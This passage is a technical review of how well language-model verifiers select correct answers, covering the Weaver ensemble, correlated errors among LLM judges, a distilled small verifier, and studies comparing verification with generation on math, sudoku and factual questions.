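Finding a good verifier accounts for a large part of the rest. On MATH-500, the highest-ranked reward model on RewardBench reaches 78.2%, hardly better than Pass@1. The best reward model for MATH-500 reaches 94.4%, one point more than Weaver, but it can't be identified without labels. Weaver is useful on this benchmark mainly because it comes close to the best verifier without anyone having to identify that verifier first. On GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, Weaver beats the best single verifier by 11.0 and 8.4 points, so the verifiers provide complementary information on those benchmarks.

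"Weak" here means imperfect, not necessarily weaker than the generator. The paper lists QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, among the judges, and several models with more than 100 billion parameters among those tested. In the paper's best-known comparison, Weaver slightly outperforms a single answer from OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini (87.7% against 86.7%), although Weaver's generator is not a reasoning model. That result needs qualifying because some of the reasoning takes place in the verifiers.

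With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator and verifiers of at most 8 billion parameters, the shortfall stays large.

| Selection rule | MATH-500 | GPQA | MMLU College | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution (Pass@1) | 49.8 | 28.3 | 64.1 | 46.6 | 47.2 |
| Majority vote | 69.0 | 30.5 | 72.7 | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Weaver | 80.0 | 47.1 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 70.0 |
| Perfect selection (Pass@100) | 99.2 | 95.2 | 98.5 | 96.8 | 97.4 |

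With the small models, the selection gain is 22.8 points and the shortfall is 27.4. The gap is slightly larger than with the larger models if it is measured as a gain, but more than six times as large if it is measured as a shortfall. The generator and the verifiers both changed, so the comparison can't show which is responsible for the difference.

### When verifiers make the same mistakes

Weaver's formula treats every vote as separate evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that language-model judges share pre-training data, model families and post-training, so the classical assumption that their errors are independent may not hold.

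Including copies of the same verifier can make an ensemble rank solutions wrongly. Suppose the ensemble consists of Ann and three identical copies of Bob. The formula counts Bob's verdict three times, so it gives a solution a 0.20 probability of being correct if only Ann accepts it and 0.34 if only the copies of Bob do. Since the copies add no information, Bob should be counted once, which changes the probabilities to 0.50 and 0.14 and reverses the ranking.

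The accuracy estimates also get worse, because the method treats agreement as a sign of skill. With Ann and two copies of Bob, the equations put the difference between t and u at 1.02 for each Bob, higher than the 1.00 of a perfect verifier. Ann is the best verifier, but she appears nearly useless because she disagrees with two others that always agree with each other. Her estimated difference falls from 0.6 to 0.18.

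Real verifiers are not exact copies, but their errors can be closely related. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation φ between two models' errors was 0.391. For k judges, the number of independent votes whose average would be equally noisy is

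effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges this gives 2.18, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. On the main dataset the panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and 94.0% in a simulation with independent errors. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

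Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Pairs from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families. When the judges reasoned before answering, the average correlation rose to 0.456. Reasoning may improve an individual verifier, as it often does after training, but still make an ensemble less diverse.

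Judging sentences differs from checking solutions, and people often disagree about such sentences. The test closest to verification is RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses. There the correlation was 0.44, and the panel scored 92.7%, below the best judge's 95.5%. Kohli also tried the Dawid-Skene method, which, like Weaver, estimates each judge's error rates without labels and assumes independent errors. At best it closed 10.5% of the distance to the accuracy predicted under independence, and on the main dataset it did 1.3 points worse than a plain vote.

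Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from such a panel is too strong, because the effective number of votes describes a plain average. Giving all the weight to the best judge would have beaten the average on RewardBench by 2.8 points, whatever the correlation. But good weights are hard to find without labels when agreement is a poor guide to accuracy.

Weights that account for correlation have produced mixed results. In Kohli's experiments, they closed 20.6% of the distance on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on another dataset. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) found dependence among 18 models, both within and between model families. With three judges on MMLU-Pro, giving dependent judges less weight was more accurate than a majority vote or weights based on accuracy alone.

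Multi-Agent Verification, which Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du proposed in 2025, varies its verifiers partly through prompts. Each verifier checks one aspect of a solution and approves or rejects it, and the system picks the solution with the most approvals. The verifiers can differ in the aspect they check, their checking strategy and their underlying model. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested the method, it averaged 71.6%, slightly below a majority vote. But their only judge was Llama 3.3 70B, which had also written the solutions. Because the test used a single judge model, it is weak evidence about the original design, which used two Gemini models. It does suggest that asking one model different questions is a poor substitute for using different models.

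### Is Weaver's independence assumption safe?

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average correlation of only about 0.03 between verifiers' scores and take it as a sign of diversity. This doesn't establish that the verifiers' errors are independent, because good verifiers should correlate simply by responding to correctness. Ann's and Bob's votes have a correlation of 0.17 even though their errors are independent. An average of 0.03 could mean that many verifiers carry little information, or that positive and negative correlations cancel out. A proper test would measure correlation separately among correct solutions and among wrong ones.

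The paper contains some evidence that the verifiers are not independent. It finds links between their scores, which weaken after Weaver turns the scores into votes and drops unsuitable verifiers. Adding verifiers also helps less as the ensemble grows, which the paper attributes to correlated biases on hard problems.

If every verifier is reliable on easy problems and unreliable on hard ones, their errors will cluster on the hard ones and can look shared, even when the verifiers err independently on any given problem. Fitting Weaver separately to groups of problems of similar difficulty, with thresholds tuned for each group, raised the average by 4.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter setting and by one point in the 70-billion-parameter setting. Those gains are optimistic because the grouping used true labels. In Kohli's study, differences in difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained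 only 6.8% of the panel's deficit on the main dataset.

A verifier's errors on different solutions to the same problem may also be correlated. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports such a correlation in groups of solutions for reinforcement learning, but does not separate it from differences in difficulty. A bias that raises every score on a problem equally does not affect selection, because the ranking stays the same, but it can make a filter accept wrong solutions. A bias that favours one popular wrong answer harms both selection and filtering, and verifiers that share it will agree on that answer.

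Weaver can tolerate some dependence between verifiers because it only has to rank the solutions to each problem. Counting the same evidence several times may raise an estimated probability from 0.7 to 0.99 without changing which solution ranks first. The measured gains show that the formula is useful on these benchmarks, but its probability estimates are less reliable than its rankings.

### A small model trained on the ensemble's scores

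Running the full ensemble takes far more computation than generating the solutions. To reduce that computation, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained ModernBERT-Large, a model with about 400 million parameters, to predict Weaver's probability from the problem and one solution. This discriminative verifier is trained on the ensemble's estimates instead of true labels.

On GPQA Diamond, the distilled verifier kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy according to the body of the paper, or 98.7% according to the abstract. The paper sometimes describes this as a share of Weaver's accuracy gain, which would be a stronger result. The distilled verifier's reported lead of 23.2 points over majority voting implies an accuracy of about 70.6%, which means it kept about 95% of Weaver's gain over Pass@1. It uses 99.97% less computation for verification, or about 97% less in total when the computation for writing the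 solutions is included.

Most of this ensemble's advantage therefore requires neither a large verifier nor a written rationale at test time. The judges in the ensemble write rationales, but the small model can learn from their verdicts without writing any itself. Lee and colleagues found that discriminative verifiers do much worse when they train on little data from a single subject. Discriminative verifiers should do best in conditions like these, where the training data closely matches the test and includes 100 solutions per problem, each scored by the ensemble.

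The small model was trained on 80% of the data and tested on the remaining 20%, with the same generator and benchmark in both. The result is much stronger if no problem appears in both parts, since a model trained on other solutions to a test question could have partly memorized which answer the ensemble preferred. Even with separate problems, a model of this size is unlikely to solve graduate-level science questions in a single pass, so it may rely on features that distinguish Llama's correct solutions from its wrong ones, such as signs of confusion in the text. These features could fail with another generator. Testing the same small model on a new generator and a new subject would show how much of the ensemble's skill it has learned. The test would also need an identical model trained on true labels for comparison, because a model trained to imitate the ensemble also learns the mistakes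 its verifiers share.

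## What part of the gap comes from the task and from the solutions being judged?

Every measured gap depends on a particular verifier, so researchers can't tell from the number alone how much of the gap comes from the task. A good result shows that verification is possible, but a poor one may only mean that the verifier is poor. To separate these effects, researchers have to keep the verifier the same and change the problems or the solutions. Such experiments show that a verifier can be useful for detecting one generator's mistakes and nearly useless for detecting another's.

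### What one verifier's result can establish

A verifier's measured gain is a lower bound on what verification could add, and its measured shortfall is an upper bound on the shortfall that no verifier could remove. Suppose that, for a fixed set of samples, Pass@1 is 40% and Pass@16 is 80%. If a verifier reaches 55%, verification can add at least 15 points, and at most 25 points are out of reach for every verifier. If a better verifier reaches 70%, these bounds become 30 and 10 points. Testing a worse verifier changes neither bound.

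The upper bound moved in this way when Lee and colleagues replaced a discriminative verifier with a generative one on MMLU-Pro. The shortfall fell by about five points, so the questions did not cause that part of the shortfall.

The bounds apply to a verifier's true accuracy, which a test on 30 or 100 problems only estimates. Trying many verifiers or thresholds on the test problems and reporting the best result also makes the lower bound too high.

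How much of the shortfall must remain depends on what the verifier may use. With unlimited computation, a verifier could solve any mathematics problem in these benchmarks itself and select perfectly, so none of the shortfall would be unavoidable. Some becomes unavoidable only when the verifier has a fixed amount of computation or lacks some information. For example, Davidson and colleagues use past lottery numbers as a test. A model that never saw the winning numbers and cannot look them up has no way to tell them from invented ones, however long it reasons. This limit follows from the missing information, whereas a failed experiment would not show that the failure was unavoidable.

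Exact checkers are at the other extreme. A proof assistant, for example, is a program that tests every step of a formal proof against fixed rules. If a system samples formal proofs and a proof assistant checks them, the success rate equals Pass@K and the shortfall is zero. The system then fails only when the generator produces no valid proof. The proof assistant cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem, so it is exact only for the formal version.

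Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 7B on its own filtered answers over several rounds and found that Pass@K fell for large K, meaning the model had lost some rare correct answers. Pass@K did not fall when they filtered with true labels to imitate an exact checker, but it did fall when the much larger Qwen-1.5 72B was the verifier. They attribute the drop to the generator converging on wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The loss therefore came from the verifier's errors, not from repeated training itself.

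### Sudoku is easy to check, but not for most models

Sudoku, generalized to grids of any size, is a standard example of a task where checking is easier than solving. A program can check a completed grid in one pass through its rows, columns and blocks, but the time known methods need to solve a puzzle can grow exponentially with grid size. If this theoretical difference determined the measured gap, models should gain a lot from checking their own sudoku solutions.

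Song and colleagues tested models on 288 puzzles on 4-by-4 grids, each with a single solution. The models reasoned in text both when solving and when checking, and most of them gained nothing. The table shows some of the results in percent, with the last column calculated by addition.

| Model | Accuracy | Gain (points) | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
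| Qwen-2 7B | 2.09 | −0.07 | 2.02 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 8.82 | 16.99 | 25.81 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 2.02 | 1.23 | 3.25 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.68 | 5.50 | 7.18 |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.63 | −0.84 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.86 | −0.86 | 0.00 |

Checking nearly tripled the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B, a far larger improvement than the 2 to 3 points this model typically gained on grade-school mathematics. Song and colleagues conclude that only the largest models can improve themselves on this task. But size isn't enough, since Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B have the same number of parameters and had almost the same accuracy before checking, yet checking halved one model's accuracy and quadrupled the other's. Llama-2 70B's filter left almost no correct solutions.

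The puzzles are the same in every row, so the differences must come from the models. An exact checker, which takes only a few lines of code, would show how often each model generated a correct solution but failed to select it. If all the puzzles were equally hard for Qwen-2 1.5B, 128 attempts would include a correct solution for 55% of them, and the checker would always find it. The true figure is probably much lower because puzzles differ in difficulty, but it can't be estimated from the 0.04-point gain the model achieved as its own verifier.

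Song and colleagues suggest that models' training data contains many examples of mathematics being checked but hardly any of sudoku being checked, though they acknowledge that this explanation is post hoc. The theoretical difference between checking and solving sudoku concerns how the work grows as grids get larger, so it does not show how hard either task is for a language model on a small puzzle. There are only 288 valid completed 4 by 4 grids, and a program could solve any puzzle of that size by trying them all.

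### Can a model recognise facts that it cannot recall?

Trivia should be the opposite case. A model needs to have learned a date or name to answer a question about it, and it seems to need the same fact to check an answer. Song and colleagues called the task unimprovable after testing it on 3,610 factual questions from the Natural Questions benchmark. Qwen-2 72B answered 41.45% correctly, and checking added 0.28 points with one threshold and subtracted 0.05 with another. No model gained as much as one point, and Llama-2 13B lost 2.31 points with one of its thresholds.

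They used only one verification method for these questions, the probability of the word "Correct", and it can be unreliable. On grade-school mathematics, it lowered Qwen-1.5 14B's score by 5.61 points, while a reasoned verdict raised it by 1.79. But the same method raised the four Qwen-2 models' mathematics scores by 2.4 to 5.3 points, so their near-zero gains on trivia suggest that something about the task matters. The sampled answers may have varied too little. If a model gives the same answer to a question nearly every time, Pass@K is close to Pass@1 and even a perfect verifier would gain almost nothing.

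In May 2026, Davidson and colleagues reported a robust gap on factual questions. It is almost impossible to know how often a model has seen a real fact, so they controlled this by inventing 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote each fact in ten different sentences, trained eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences, and tested the models after every pass through the data. Generation questions ask for the cure. Verification questions propose a right or a wrong cure, and the verification score is the average of the accuracy on right cures and the accuracy on wrong ones, so a model that accepts everything gets 50%.

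All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. For a while, verification was well above chance and generation was close to zero. The gap usually closed as generation improved with more training, though one small model, Phi-4 Mini, kept a gap throughout. When the researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts, generation collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and levelled off higher. The gap reopened even though the questions had not changed. So on factual questions, the size of the gap depends on the model's training history as well as the type of task.

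### Why the two studies disagree about facts

Davidson and colleagues suggest that the earlier result arose because the models had seen the trivia facts often enough for generation to catch up with verification. This cannot be true of most of the questions, because the best Qwen-2 model answered fewer than half of them correctly. The explanation works better if the model has learned some facts thoroughly and hardly seen the others, with few in between, because neither group would have a gap.

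The studies also measure different things. Song and colleagues measure selection gain, which requires at least one correct answer among the model's own samples. While Davidson's models could verify a fact but not generate it, their samples would contain almost no correct answers, so the selection gain would be close to zero. Razin and colleagues' model had the same problem with Hamiltonian cycles. Both findings can therefore be true of the same model and the same fact. Davidson and colleagues did not test best-of-N selection, so their results do not show how much a system would gain from choosing among its own factual answers.

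The source of the wrong answers also differs. Researchers supplied them in the synthetic experiments and the tests on real facts, but in selection the model has to reject its own mistakes, which it was already likely to generate.

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial models, using S&P 500 stock index closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which differ in how much people write about them. The models tended to be unable to generate or verify older and less widely covered facts, but did both well for recent stock prices. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 generated the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones.

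Their averages over all three datasets are less convincing, because the gaps in that comparison are not corrected for guessing. A model that can verify exactly the facts it can generate, and guesses on the rest, would have a verification accuracy equal to its generation accuracy plus half the remainder. The last column of the table gives this figure.

| Model | Generation (%) | Verification (%) | Expected from guessing (%) |
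|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 83 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 82 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 67 | 68 |
| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 73 | 72.5 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30 | 63 | 65 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0 | 39 | 50 |

Guessing accounts for nearly all of the average gap. It would also produce the paper's finding that smaller models have wider gaps, since a model that generates fewer facts has more left to guess. GPT 5.4 nano has the widest gap, 39 points, even though its verifier does worse than a coin toss. The averages may hide real gaps on some facts, because poor results on the lottery numbers could cancel them out. On the 2013 basketball games, measured accuracy was 84%, while guessing would give 75%. This result and the results on the synthetic facts are the better evidence that models can recognise some facts they cannot recall.

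More reasoning hardly helps models verify such facts. Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium changed GPT 5.4's verification accuracy from 73% to 75% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 83% to 84%. Most of the change in GPT 5.4 came from accepting more answers, both right and wrong. Such small gains are expected if checking a fact depends on stored knowledge, because longer reasoning cannot supply a score the model never learned.

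A verifier's false-positive rate also depends on how plausible the wrong answers are, and a generator tends to produce plausible ones. When the researchers retrained their models on a changed version of each invented fact, the models generated the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one. Commercial models showed a weaker form of this on the weekly Billboard song chart. They were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same position a week earlier or later.

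### Stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to find

Song and colleagues varied the generator and the verifier separately within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. The gain rose with verifier size when the generator was fixed, and fell with generator size when the verifier was fixed. They attribute the fall to larger generators making errors that are harder to detect.

The gain could also fall because a generator that is usually right leaves less to improve. This may explain much of the fall for Qwen-2, whose largest model solves 82% of grade-school problems. It is less likely to explain the fall for Llama-2, whose accuracy on the same benchmark rises only from 12% to 48%. In that range, a verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 50% of wrong ones would gain more from a stronger generator, with a gain of 7.5 points at 12% accuracy and 14.4 at 48%. A falling gain therefore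 suggests that the errors became harder to find. The argument is not conclusive, because this calculation applies to a single prompt. If a model always solves some problems and never solves the others, choosing among its solutions to each problem cannot raise its accuracy.

Measuring error rates separately avoids this difficulty. *Variation in Verification* used 15 models, from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma to GPT-4o, as both generators and verifiers, giving 225 pairs. It tested them on 2,347 math problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 tests of reasoning in ordinary language. Each model wrote 64 solutions to every problem, and the paper measured a problem's difficulty by the share of solutions that were correct, averaged over all 15 models. The verifiers then reasoned about a sample of these solutions, with equal numbers of correct and wrong ones where possible, and gave a verdict on each.

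To compare generators fairly, the researchers measured true-positive rates only on problems that every generator had solved at least once, and correct-rejection rates only on problems that every generator had failed at least once. With stronger generators, true-positive rates rose slightly and were mostly above 0.7, but correct-rejection rates fell sharply. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B.

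The odds rule shows how this affects a filter. Suppose both generators are right half the time on the same problem, and the same verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions from either. Filtering then raises accuracy by about 25 points for the weaker generator, to 75%, but by only about 3 points for the stronger one, to 53%.

According to the paper, this happens because weak generators make more superficial errors. A language model searched 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic arithmetic mistakes and missing final answers, and found fewer in those from stronger generators. A strong generator is more likely to overlook a case at the start and then reason consistently, so a reader who checks each line against the one before finds nothing wrong. Some of the 83% that Qwen2.5-72B accepted may also have been correct. If a benchmark's reference answer is wrong, a strong generator is more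 likely than a weak one to give the true answer and have it marked as an error. The paper used several graders to catch equivalent answers, but that would not correct a wrong reference answer.

The generator's strength matters, and so does its relation to the verifier. In *Variation in Verification*, Lu and colleagues found verification particularly effective when the two come from different model families. A gap measured with a model's own solutions may therefore be smaller than one measured with equally difficult solutions from an unrelated model.

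### Where a stronger verifier adds little

Verifiers find weak generators' errors more easily, so filtering solutions with a verifier can bring a weak generator's accuracy close to a stronger one's. On mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the difference was 2.5 points. This is a favourable example. Over whole subject areas, filtering usually removed 30% to 50% of such differences.

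*Variation in Verification* also compared GPT-4o with a much smaller verifier, Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o's advantage shrank in three situations, each with a different cause.

| Situation | Why the two verifiers do about equally well |
|---|---|
| Very easy problems | Both recognise correct solutions, and few wrong ones remain to remove |
| Very hard problems | Both reject many correct solutions |
| Strong generators | Both accept most wrong solutions |

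In all three, filtering with either verifier raised accuracy by at most about 10 points. Using the smaller model there would lose little accuracy, but verification would not help much anyway.

The paper concludes that larger verifiers cannot overcome "fundamental verification challenges". This is true for the easy problems, where the generator leaves almost no room for improvement. For hard problems and strong generators, the evidence shows only that many errors remain and that neither of these two models from 2024 finds them. Their results put an upper bound on the unavoidable shortfall, and a verifier with better training, tools or more computation might lower that bound.

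Some of the pattern does depend on the verifier. The same study tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their thinking modes. Their rate of correct rejections rose as problems got easier, while the rate for ordinary models had no consistent relation to difficulty. The reasoning models still found strong generators' errors harder to detect.

### Checking a solution or solving the problem again

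A verifier that writes a rationale can look for mistakes in the candidate solution's argument, or it can solve the problem itself and compare the final answers. The second approach doesn't require any skill at checking, so a gain from it is weak evidence that verification is easier than generation.

A verifier that only solves the problem and compares answers would be recognisable from the solutions it accepts. It would accept a correct solution only when it solved the problem itself, and a wrong one only when it made the same mistake. The table gives the resulting rates, assuming that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. Balanced accuracy is the average of the rates at which the verifier accepts correct solutions and rejects wrong ones, and guessing gives 50%.

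| Verifier solves | Answer format | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Three options | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| 0% | Ten options | 0% | 89% | 44% |
| 0% | Open-ended | 0% | about 100% | about 50% |
| 60% | Three options | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| 60% | Open-ended | 60% | about 100% | about 80% |

*Variation in Verification* shows some of this pattern. Verifiers did worse than guessing on hard reasoning problems, many of which have only three options, but not in mathematics or on the ten-option knowledge questions. The researchers also had a language model read GPT-4o's rationales. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrong rejections contained a mistake it had made when solving the problem itself.

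That figure shows that solving plays a part, but not how large a part. The instructions for the analysis defined solving to include any statement, even an implicit or partial one, about what the right answer or inference should be, so recalculating a single step would count. About 61% of the wrong rejections contained no such mistake.

Other results do not fit a verifier that only solves the problem itself and compares answers. Such a verifier would reject nearly all wrong answers to open-ended mathematics problems, since two models would rarely reach the same wrong number by chance. But Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions. Either the two models make the same mistakes very often, or the verifier follows the solution's reasoning and accepts it.

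The ability to find a flaw in someone else's solution seems to be partly separate from the ability to solve the problem. On one set of hard mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40% and Qwen3-32B about 60%. If they verified solutions by solving each problem and comparing answers, their balanced accuracies would be about 70% and 80%, but both were about 70%. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, yet their balanced accuracies differed by about 10 points.

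Instructions differ on whether verifiers should solve the problem themselves. For mathematics, Song and colleagues asked for a justification of at most 50 words, which leaves little room to solve anything but a short problem. In a baseline prompt from Zhang, Fu and colleagues' work on AgentV-RL, the verifier is instructed not to solve the problem again unless it needs a single trivial derivation. By contrast, the step verifier in *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, is instructed to derive the result by another route where feasible, or to test it on special cases. It has its own computational tools and sees only the step under review and the earlier results that the step relies on. Deriving the result again makes sense when the aim is a reliable result rather than a measure of how much easier checking is than solving, because a second derivation may avoid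 the first one's mistake.

Selection can produce a large gain without any checking. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. As a verifier, it solves the problem again and accepts a candidate if the answers match, so it accepts a correct candidate 40% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. Filtering raises accuracy from 40% to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.06), or about 73%. This 33-point selection gain comes entirely from agreement between samples, as in self-consistency. If the model instead gave the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, the same procedure would lower accuracy to 31%.

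When the verifier is a stronger model than the generator and solves the problem again, the gain reflects how much better it solves problems than the generator does. The larger verifiers in Song and colleagues' experiment may have gained more partly because they could solve more of the problems. It is therefore useful to compare the accuracy after selection with the accuracy the verifier would reach by answering directly. If the verifier solves 80% of the problems itself and selection reaches only 70%, relying on the weaker generator's solutions has made the result worse. A verification as long as a solution also uses computation that could have generated another solution for voting.

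Verification would be easier in a stronger sense if a verifier could judge solutions to problems it cannot solve, or reach the same accuracy with much less computation than solving takes. Exact sudoku checkers meet both conditions. Razin and colleagues' model for Hamiltonian cycles judged solutions to problems it could not solve, as their theorem allows. But on the hardest problems in *Variation in Verification*, prompted verifiers improved little even as they became better at solving.
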